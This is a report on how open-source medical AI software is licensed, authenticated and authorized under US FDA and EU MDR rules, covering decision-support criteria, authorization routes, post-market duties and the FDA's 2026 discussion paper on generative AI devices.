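# Regulatory authorization and authentication of open-source medical AI software

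## What licensing and authentication mean for medical software

Open-source medical AI is software, or a trained model, that anyone may download and use to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Universities, hospitals and technology companies publish it in public repositories, usually free of charge. In the United States and the European Union, software that its maker intends for a medical purpose generally counts as a medical device. The maker of most such software needs permission from a regulator, or from an independent body designated by a state, before supplying it for that purpose. Most open-source medical AI has no such permission, but some of it still reaches patients.

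Open-source medical AI models are easy to obtain. TorchXRayVision, a free library of chest X-ray datasets and models by Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, installs with one command, and about a dozen lines of Python load a neural network and run it on an image. The network produces a score for each of 18 findings, including pneumonia, fracture and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A hospital then has to determine whether copyright law lets it use the software, whether a regulator has permitted the software's use on patients, and whether the file on its computer is the version that somebody tested.

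People call medical software "licensed" when they mean that it has a copyright license or that a regulator has approved it, and they use "authenticated" for both a regulator's approval and a check on a file. This report therefore uses separate terms. A *software license* sets the copyright terms on which others may use, change and share code or model weights (the numbers a model has learned in training). It is unrelated to medical safety. *Authorization* is permission from a regulator or designated body to market software for a medical purpose. *Authentication* means checking that the software in use is the exact version that was tested or authorized, and that it comes from the expected source.

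The package index that distributes TorchXRayVision publishes a digital fingerprint for each file of the release, which can confirm that the package arrived intact but not that the user has loaded suitable weights. The library offers seven sets of weights for its standard network, and only one was trained for all 18 outputs. The developers warn that some scores from the others are random. Stanford's CheXpert dataset, for instance, has no labels for nodule, mass or hernia. A hospital that loaded the weights trained on it would still get a score for each of these, but those scores would be meaningless.

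An open-source license does not show that medical software is authorized for clinical use or that a particular copy is authentic, and each of these has to be checked separately. For example, RAD-DINO is a Microsoft model that turns chest X-rays into numerical features for other programs to use. Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO* lists the permissive open-source MIT license and also states that the model "is not meant to be used for clinical practice". Other people have posted copies under their own accounts. A hospital that used one of those copies without checking it would have a valid software license, but no regulatory authorization and no assurance that the copy matched Microsoft's original.

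*MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical AI agents, reports that the code for VISTA3D, a model that outlines organs in three-dimensional scans, has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, while the weights are licensed only for non-commercial research and evaluation. A private clinic could confirm that its copy of the weights matches the original byte for byte and still have neither the right to use them in paid care nor a regulator's permission. If a hospital pirated a commercial product that a regulator had authorized, it would have no right to copy the product and no assurance that the copy was unaltered.

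RAD-DINO also shows that a model's license can change while the model stays the same. In April 2025, Microsoft still listed the model in its catalog under an earlier license, abbreviated MSRLA. Later that year, Microsoft's *rad-dino* repository contained a new MIT license file, but the main weights file had not changed in more than a year. The research-only notice also stayed the same.

### Open code and open weights

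Software is *open-source* when its publisher releases the code and lets anyone inspect, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licenses, does not allow a license to restrict use in a particular field. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that MIT, Apache and the other traditional licenses therefore cannot restrict use by application domain, such as medicine. A publisher who doesn't want a model used in clinical care has to put the warning outside the license or use a nonstandard license.

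The usual solution is a *research-use notice*, a statement that the software is for research and not for patient care. 3D Slicer, a free program for viewing and measuring medical images, has carried one since 2005, when lawyers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston drafted its license. The license states in capitals that clinical applications are "neither recommended nor advised". The project describes this line as a disclaimer rather than a legal restriction, meant to make clear that the user is responsible for clinical use, not the hospital or the other developers. The license therefore permits clinical use, but the developers advise against it and no regulator has authorized it.

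An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters people can download, often without the data or code that produced them. For example, Google releases the weights of its MedGemma models for medical text and images under its own terms, but not the training code or training data. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), there is still no settled boundary between open-source AI and open-weight or merely "source-available" AI. The Open Source Initiative has tried to define this boundary in its Open Source AI Definition, which requires the full training and inference code, the parameters under approved terms, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a competent outsider to build a similar system.

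*Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with searches to September 2026, scored 45 models against the definition and found none that clearly met it. Sixteen had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, and users could also download the weights of 15 of those without requesting access. Six had no declared license. Readers who assume that "open-source" in a medical AI paper means free reuse will be wrong more often than right. The 45 models are only a selection, and five are general-purpose models on which medical ones build, so the exact shares matter less than the pattern.

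Even a declared license may not list every restriction on a model. The weights of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, are released under Apache 2.0, but its developers' ethical statement restricts clinical and commercial use, and its 8-billion-parameter version is derived from a Meta model that has its own additional terms. Prov-GigaPath, a model for pathology slides, is also under Apache 2.0, but users must fill in a form to get it, and the form adds a research-use condition. Alkaeed and colleagues found four other pathology models under a license that forbids distributing adapted versions, so a hospital could not tune one to its own patients and share the result with another hospital.

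It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Courts accept that source code can be copyrighted, but weights come out of an automated training process, and copyright requires a human author. There is no settled precedent, so it is also unclear how much of a copyright license on a weights file is enforceable.

### How intended purpose works

*Medical device software* is software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, so a hospital's billing program doesn't qualify. A program that automatically analyzes X-ray images to suggest or exclude a condition does, according to MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The MDCG is a committee of EU member states, and its guidance is influential but not binding.

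The *intended purpose*, called "intended use" in US law, is the use that the maker states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. A good statement of it is specific. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from IMDRF, a forum of national device regulators, suggests naming the disease, patients, users, setting and contraindications, as well as the software's inputs and outputs and where the output enters the clinical workflow. For example, "Flags possible pneumothorax on adult chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those images first" includes most of these details, while "Analyzes chest X-rays" includes almost none.

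Suppose a university group writes a program that outlines the liver on CT scans and offers it to epidemiologists, who want to measure the livers of 5,000 people and see how volume changes with age. MDCG gives software intended only for epidemiological studies as an example of what falls outside the device rules, because its action is not for the benefit of individual patients. If the group then offers the same program to surgeons, to work out how much of a particular patient's liver they can safely remove, the program becomes a medical device, even though its code and the outline it produces for a given scan have not changed.

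Software's intended purpose, not its functionality, determines whether it is a medical device, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises device makers. Many engineers find this odd because they expect the rules to follow what software does. Under the EU guidance, the risk that software may harm someone is also not a criterion for whether it is a device, though it greatly affects how strictly the rules then treat it.

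A weakness of this principle is that an AI system's written purpose may not match its actual influence on clinicians. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies this mismatch as the main difficulty in deciding when decision support becomes a device. A surgeon who has grown used to good outlines from a research tool may start to rely on them, regardless of the tool's label. The maker's promotional statements also form part of the intended purpose, so a research-use notice on a repository is hard to reconcile with a video from the same group that shows surgeons how to plan an operation with the program. The detailed tests differ between the United States and the European Union, as does the significance of a free upload, which EU law may or may not treat as placing a device on the market.

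Publishing code, using it in research and using it on patients are legally different acts. The developer who uploads the liver program, the doctoral student who runs it on archived scans and the surgeon who opens it before an operation may all have identical files, so the use cannot be determined from the files alone.

### What an authorization covers

An authorization covers a named version of a product, for a stated use, from a responsible manufacturer. Each of these limits has practical force.

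The software version matters because a revision can change results. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring*, a review of eye scans as a way to follow disease, warns that retraining or revised segmentation can alter a patient's apparent course without any biological change. A doctor comparing this year's scan with last year's could then mistake a software change for disease progression. Regulators can agree in advance to specified future changes, but *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* notes that updates outside such a plan, and retraining on a hospital's own data, may require new validation. The stated use matters just as much. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorized, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cautions hospitals choosing tools that being listed does not cover uses beyond a device's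 intended purpose.

The *manufacturer* is the legal person responsible for a device's design, evidence, authorization and monitoring, even if others wrote most of the code. For example, the company Polarean sells XENOVIEW VDP, an FDA-authorized program for evaluating lung ventilation that runs on 3D Slicer code. Polarean, rather than Slicer's many contributors, is the manufacturer of that product.

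A manufacturer works under a *quality management system*, its documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring a product. If a programmer fixes a bug in an X-ray tool, for example, these procedures determine who reviews the fix, which tests to run again, who signs the release and how the company will learn of any problems the fix causes in hospitals. Manufacturers usually show that they have such a system with a certificate to ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management systems in the medical device industry.

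A public repository fits this scheme badly. Ecosyste.ms' *TorchXRayVision*, a page of repository statistics, lists 19 releases of the library and 233 forks, which are separate copies that their owners can alter. It is unclear which release an authorization would name. If a regulator authorized one, none of the forks would inherit the authorization, however small the difference, and a user who searched for the model by name might find any of them. The Johner Institute also describes organizational problems. A community that is not an organization has difficulty controlling who writes, reviews and approves each document and piece of code. Doctoral students graduate and take their knowledge with them. Without a buyer and a seller, the developers may not know who is using the software, and so may not know whom to warn when they find a fault.

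The regulatory requirements are the same whether the code is public or secret, and a company can take a snapshot of a public repository, freeze it, test it and accept the manufacturer's duties for that snapshot. Slicer's founders planned for this. Their license excludes contributions under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the GPL as well, because mixing such code with private code would make things harder for device companies. In *ChatGPT denotes 3D Slicer FDA-cleared?*, a thread on the project's forum, a participant explains that companies that want to take responsibility for selling medical products may use the technology at no charge, but that Slicer as its developers distribute it is not such a product.

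### Model, application and service

Claims about "approved AI" are often imprecise because they confuse a model, an application and a service. A *model* is the trained part, which turns an input into an output. RAD-DINO is a model that produces features, and it is of no use to a radiologist on its own because somebody has to train a classifier on those features before it can name a disease. An *application*, such as XENOVIEW VDP, is the program around one or more models that loads the scan, prepares it, runs the calculation and displays the result. Regulators normally assess the application as its manufacturer has defined it. MDCG expects manufacturers to tell users exactly which components make up the product and which of them carry the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules. Authorization of an application does not cover a model taken out of it and used elsewhere.

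A *service* is the application a hospital runs from day to day, its connections to the patient records, and the people who watch over both. Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs (2022), in *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models*, describe a model as one piece of a longer production pipeline, most of which does not come with the open-source code. Two episodes at their hospital system, NYU Langone Health in New York, show why the rest is needed. In the first, an upgrade of the electronic records changed the data reaching a model. A monitoring system flagged the change, and staff corrected the way the records fed the model. In the second, researchers had trained a model to predict death within two months, then found on new patients that one group with lung cancer kept living longer than it predicted. Between training and testing, the FDA had approved the cancer drug pembrolizumab. The model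 file had not changed, so a check of its fingerprint would have passed. Its predictions were wrong because treatment had changed, and only people comparing them with what happened to patients could have noticed.

Someone at the hospital therefore has to be responsible for this work. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* lists what an institution should decide beforehand, including who reviews the alerts, how quickly they do so, what happens when the system is down, and who investigates when something goes wrong. The hospital has to assign staff to these roles whether it downloads open-source software or buys an authorized application.

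## What US law requires of open-source clinical AI

US device law has no exemption for open-source software. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its intended use. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes the central phrase, "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The definition also covers products for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It applies regardless of the software's price, its license or whether the public can read the code. A volunteer group that offers a free program for finding lung cancer on CT scans is offering a device, as is a company that charges hospitals for the same program.

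FDA regulations define intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The agency may infer that intent from what they say and from how they design and distribute the product. If a program carries a research-use notice but formats its output as a report for the patient's chart, the format is evidence that the program is intended for clinical use.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes five kinds of software function. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists them as administrative support for health care facilities, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer, storage or display of data, and clinical decision support. None of the five exclusions depends on the software license.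 The most important for AI is *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. It is excluded from the device definition only if it meets four criteria.

### The four criteria for decision support

The FDA sets out how it reads the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that binds neither the agency nor the public. To fall outside the definition, a software function must meet all four:

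1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

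The first two criteria classify software by its inputs, and the line between them can be hard to draw. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA staff concede that the two lie on a continuum. In one of their examples, five successive intervals between heartbeats are enough to count as a pattern.

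The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring an excluded function back under device law, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Two open-source tools under the criteria

An open-source program that marks suspected nodules on chest CT scans for a radiologist fails the first criterion because it analyzes a medical image. FDA guidance applies the same reasoning to software that enhances an image, takes measurements from it or identifies normal structures. A program that only outlines the liver therefore fails too if its maker intends it for patient care, even though it makes no diagnosis. Offering the radiologist a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer wouldn't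 change this. Neither would publishing the code and training data, because meeting the fourth criterion doesn't make up for failing the first. For the same reason, most open-source AI for radiology and pathology is a device if its maker offers it for clinical use.

Suppose another group publishes a program that reads a doctor's notes on a patient with high blood pressure and lists the treatments that a current guideline recommends. The program can meet the first criterion because it works from text, which may include a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. It meets the second because notes and guidelines are medical information, and the third because it lists options for a doctor to consider. The FDA gives matching a patient's diagnosis to guidelines for high blood pressure as an example of a function that can stay outside the definition.

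The fourth criterion is harder to meet. The FDA recommends that the developer state the program's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the program works, what data its makers relied on and how it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the output should identify missing or unexpected information. In the agency's example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure shows the doctor how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each option.

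Open code helps only a little with this. The FDA asks for an adequate explanation of the software "whether or not it is proprietary", and a doctor cannot tell from eight billion published parameters why a program ranked one drug above another. If the hypertension program applies written rules, it can display the rule it used. A language model might give the same advice with no traceable basis. Its developers would have to add one, for instance by showing the guideline passage and the facts in the notes that it matched. Many open-weight models also come without a full account of their training data, which doctors would need to judge whether the data represent patients like their own.

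Two of the FDA's examples of software that counts as a device show how much explanation the agency expects. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is a device because the doctor cannot tell which information from the record it used, whether its developers kept the training and validation data independent, or which variables led to the suggestion. Another program ranks depression treatments by the results of clinical studies. It is also a device because the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

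The hypertension program would also become a device if its developers offered it to patients, because the exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software for urgent decisions is a device too, because a doctor who has minutes to act is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Time pressure also worsens *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The FDA therefore counts software as a device if it raises an alarm when it detects stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), even if it works only from the patient's record.

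### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published an earlier final version of this guidance in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions not in the statute. The agency replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new text on January 29 with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA replaced the guidance without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner at the time presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods a developer might describe.

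The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation rather than a list. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. One of its examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The policy would not cover the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

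In another example, the policy covers a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, provided that a professional reviews and finalizes the summary. If the program also reads the image to produce those findings, the policy no longer covers it. A hospital that replaced a text-only language model with one that accepts images, and used the new ability, could therefore lose coverage without changing anything else in its workflow.

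Under enforcement discretion, the single-answer program remains a device without authorization, and the FDA can withdraw the policy more easily than Congress can amend a statute. It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate, and the National Law Review points out that the guidance contains no method for judging this. The FDA's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic, but two specialists might reasonably choose different antibiotics for the same patient.

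Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency removed time-critical decision-making from its reading of the third criterion but kept it in the fourth. Software must meet both criteria to fall outside the device definition, so a sepsis alarm is still a device.

Lawyers disagree about how much the updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes them as incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) sees a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. Both descriptions are fair, because the effect depends on the product. Developers of image analysis software gained nothing, but groups with text-based tools for decisions that aren't urgent have more freedom than before. Sheppard Mullin also counts the FDA's January 7 withdrawal of separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software as part of the shift. However,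 the decision support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists a document with that title among the policies the agency intends to follow.

### Routes to authorization

A developer whose software is a device usually needs authorization before marketing it. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and lets manufacturers market many Class I devices and some in Class II without prior review. The three main routes for the others, according to an FDA bulletin, are 510(k) clearance, a De Novo request and premarket approval.

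Under *510(k)*, the manufacturer compares its product with a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on the market. It must show that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to sell an open-source program for outlining the liver on CT scans would look for a cleared program that outlines organs on CT scans, then test how closely its own program's outlines match those of experts. If the FDA finds the two programs substantially equivalent, it clears the new one. Open-source software can obtain clearance, as the insulin dosing app Tidepool Loop did.

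The *De Novo* route is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no suitable predicate. The FDA assesses the device on its own evidence and, if it grants the request, creates a new category with requirements for products of that type. Later manufacturers can then use the first product as their predicate. *Premarket approval* is for Class III devices and requires the most evidence, usually including clinical trials. Strictly speaking, only devices with premarket approval are "FDA-approved", so most AI products that headlines describe that way are actually cleared.

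Each route requires someone to sign the application, answer the reviewers' questions and accept a manufacturer's duties. For software that can connect to the internet, the application must contain an inventory of components, including open-source ones. Testing an unauthorized device on patients falls under separate rules for clinical studies.

### Quality systems, change plans and duties after marketing

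Since February 2, 2026, manufacturers have had to follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 into US law. A company that already follows the standard to sell in Europe therefore has less work to duplicate, but an ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt it from FDA inspection.

Under this regulation, a design change after release triggers verification, which tests whether the product still meets its specifications (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Suppose an authorized program uses an open-source library to load scans, and the library's volunteers publish a new version. The manufacturer has to decide whether to adopt it, and has to test its effect and record the decision before shipping the update, but the volunteers have no such obligations.

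A significant change may also need a new FDA submission. A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance. The plan specifies the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its nodule detector on images from a new scanner and release the result only if it still finds a stated share of nodules. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. A plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to its own device, so a hospital that downloads the weights behind a cleared product and retrains them cannot rely on it.

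Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. If it corrects or withdraws a product to reduce a health risk, it generally has to notify the FDA within 10 working days. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. They may not know this for software that a staff member downloaded from a public repository.

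Incident reports reveal little about gradual loss of accuracy, which individual doctors may not notice. In December 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款* that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will display the results. ECRI was still looking for US hospitals to take part in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals buying AI to decide who has the authority to take a device offline.

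### The evidence behind authorized devices

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The latest listed authorization was dated June 29. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff identify devices by AI-related terms in public summaries. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that image-rich diagnostic specialties account for a large share. The list identifies each device and its company but not the license of the underlying code, so it cannot be used to count how many authorized products contain open-source models.

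Almost no FDA-authorized devices use generative AI. One exception is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes it as a narrow function in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision, determines the medical content. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* overlooks UpDoc when it states that no authorized device used generative AI as of September 2026.

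Authorization for a stated use doesn't establish that patients live longer or recover faster. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Windecker and colleagues found that clinical performance studies were available for 55.9% of 903 AI devices. Such studies typically measure whether the software gives the right answer, for instance by comparing its output on stored scans with expert readings.

The figures for stronger evidence are much lower. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, covered devices authorized up to December 5, 2025. The researchers searched a trial registry and a medical literature database for studies of each device. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Only three had a study measuring outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as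 death, illness or hospital readmission.

These two results are compatible because they count different things. A manufacturer can test its program on 500 old scans and include the result in its FDA submission without registering a trial or publishing a paper. The search would also have missed trials that named a product differently or did not name it at all, so a few devices beyond the three it found may have such evidence. The share would still be very small, even with a generous correction for these missed trials.

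The 510(k) route explains much of this. Under it, the FDA checks whether a new device is equivalent to an older one, even if nobody ever tested the older one on patient outcomes. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit either, since a program might find more small nodules and lead to more biopsies without saving any lives. A hospital comparing an open-source model with a cleared product should therefore not assume that the cleared one has proven benefits. The more dependable difference is that a company must investigate when the cleared product fails.

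### Uneven enforcement

Some software that meets the device definition is in routine use without authorization. In *Bridging the gap*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Corso, Kim and colleagues at MIT trace how US rules on decision support became ambiguous. Health systems know that some of their software falls under FDA oversight, but the ambiguity and what the authors call "low-intensity enforcement" allow them to keep using it without authorization. The authors are most concerned about high-risk software that shapes the standard of care.

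Sepsis prediction is the clearest example. In April 2024 the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, through the De Novo route. By then hundreds of US hospitals had already used a sepsis model from Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, that had no FDA authorization. Both products use patient data to warn hospital staff of sepsis. Prenosis paid for a review and took on the duties that come with authorization, while Epic could reach far more patients without doing either. This gives developers a reason to avoid the FDA, and it means doctors cannot assume that a tool used in their hospital has had outside review.

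Corso and colleagues propose public disclosure of the decision support software in use, which would in effect create a public registry. They also want structured dialogue between industry and the FDA, and updates to the guidance. With a registry, a patient or researcher could find out which hospitals use which tools, and the FDA could see where unauthorized software has spread. An entry would not show that a tool works. The registry would also miss software that hospitals don't know they have, which might include a model that a resident installed on a department computer.

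Most of the widely used tools that lack authorization are proprietary, so the problem is not limited to open source. Enforcement is in one respect easier against a company such as Epic, because the FDA can readily identify who is responsible. An open-source project may have dozens of contributors in several countries, and deleting its repository would not remove the copies that hospitals already have.

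### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The existing rules are hard to apply to generative AI because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. A nodule detector has one task, which testers can sample systematically, whereas a medical chatbot can receive almost any question and may give different answers to the same question. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The agency left open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

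The paper sorts functions by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Among the paper's examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for stroke.

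Wording has little effect on how the FDA regulates a software function. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. A conversation can also move from general information to instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess whole exchanges. For software that decides who needs urgent care, the FDA counts both missed urgent cases and unnecessary referrals as errors, because sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

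According to Covington, the scheme doesn't establish which generative functions are devices or how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I, II and III. A developer could therefore place a tool on both axes and still not know whether to apply for authorization, or by which route.

#### Testing competence

The FDA is considering a premarket evaluation modeled on how doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a medical student on every future patient, so they test a range of knowledge and skills and then supervise practice. The software equivalent would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. The paper proposes ten elements, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended scope, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. Developers would choose elements based on the device's use and risk.

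The next step would be clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigor: running the system on past patients' data, running it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, testing it with actors who play patients, having clinicians judge its work on real cases, and conducting a prospective study. The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device.

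The test would cover the finished device as users will encounter it, including its prompts, data sources and safety filters. A foundation model (a general model that others adapt for particular tasks) would not qualify on its own scores. This is especially important for open-weight models, because ten hospitals might download the same weights and build ten different assistants. The FDA could not tell from the model's published benchmark results, however good, whether any of the ten is safe.

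Lenz, a device regulation specialist, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that manufacturers already carry out, and that these names may confuse as much as they clarify. Her more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary, since manufacturers derive pass marks from those requirements.

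A related proposal would license medical AI to practice, somewhat as states license clinicians. Innolitics notes that the FDA cites a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026, then adapts the idea to device law. Licensing is attractive because it would combine examination, supervised work and periodic reassessment, rather than relying on one decision before sale. But a doctor's license belongs to one identifiable person, whom a medical board can suspend. Thousands of copies of an open-weight model can run at once, each with its own prompts and adjustments, so a licensing scheme would have to specify which copies a license covered and who would be responsible for them.

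#### Master files for foundation models

A company that builds a device on another developer's foundation model may know little about the model's training or weaknesses. The FDA suggests a voluntary *master file* to deal with this. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

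Open weights solve part of the problem that master files address. A manufacturer that has downloaded a model can test it directly and keep using the same version, whereas the provider of an online model may change it without warning. But the weights do not show where the training data came from or whether it included a benchmark's questions. A master file could supply that information for an open-weight model whose developer will not publish it. The developer would have to be willing to provide it, and the FDA's paper acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A university group whose funding has ended may have nobody left to maintain a file.

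#### The dispute over monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice on how to regulate these devices, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Published responses to the paper disagree on whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a device is marketed in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. That monitoring could include periodically repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance.

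Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, strongly favors the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring, it says, continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that no earlier study could have predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that the exchange will happen. The FDA's device center has suggested similar exchanges before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. Some of the proposed controls may also require new legal powers.

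The exchange also puts patients at risk, since monitoring finds an error only after the software has made it in real care. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how quickly someone could notice the error and stop the software. The provider of an online service can collect its outputs and switch it off. The publisher of an open-weight model usually cannot see how hospitals use their copies, so monitoring and stopping the software would fall to the hospital or to a company that had adopted the model as its product. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide these duties.

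The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also plans to finalize its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. Until then, a developer who wants to market a generative tool for clinical use must apply under the existing device rules.

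## What EU law requires of open-source clinical AI

EU law doesn't exempt open-source medical software. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, applies to software according to its intended purpose, whatever its price or license. The AI Act will add duties for most medical AI from August 2028.

The MDR covers more software than US device law because it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for clinical decision support. Under MDCG guidance, software is a device if it combines general medical information with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. The program that lists guideline treatments for high blood pressure is a device in Europe, even though it can stay outside device law in the United States.

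### Qualification: is the software a device?

MDCG revised its software guidance in June 2025. The new version refers to medical device AI by name but makes no substantive changes, according to Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*. Suppose a university spin-off wants to offer an open-source model that flags possible pneumothorax on adult chest X-rays, so that a radiologist reads those images first. The guidance leads the developers through five questions:

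1. Is the product software? Yes, because it turns input data into output data.
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it control one, such as the X-ray machine? No, it works on finished images.
3. Does it do more than store, transmit or simply search data? Yes, it analyzes the images.
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Yes, it changes whose X-ray the radiologist sees first.
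5. Does it have a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or prognosis? Yes, it helps to diagnose a collapsed lung.

The answer to the third question depends on the search's purpose. A program that retrieves a patient's old X-rays by date performs a simple search, but one that searches the images for findings that support a diagnosis is a medical device.

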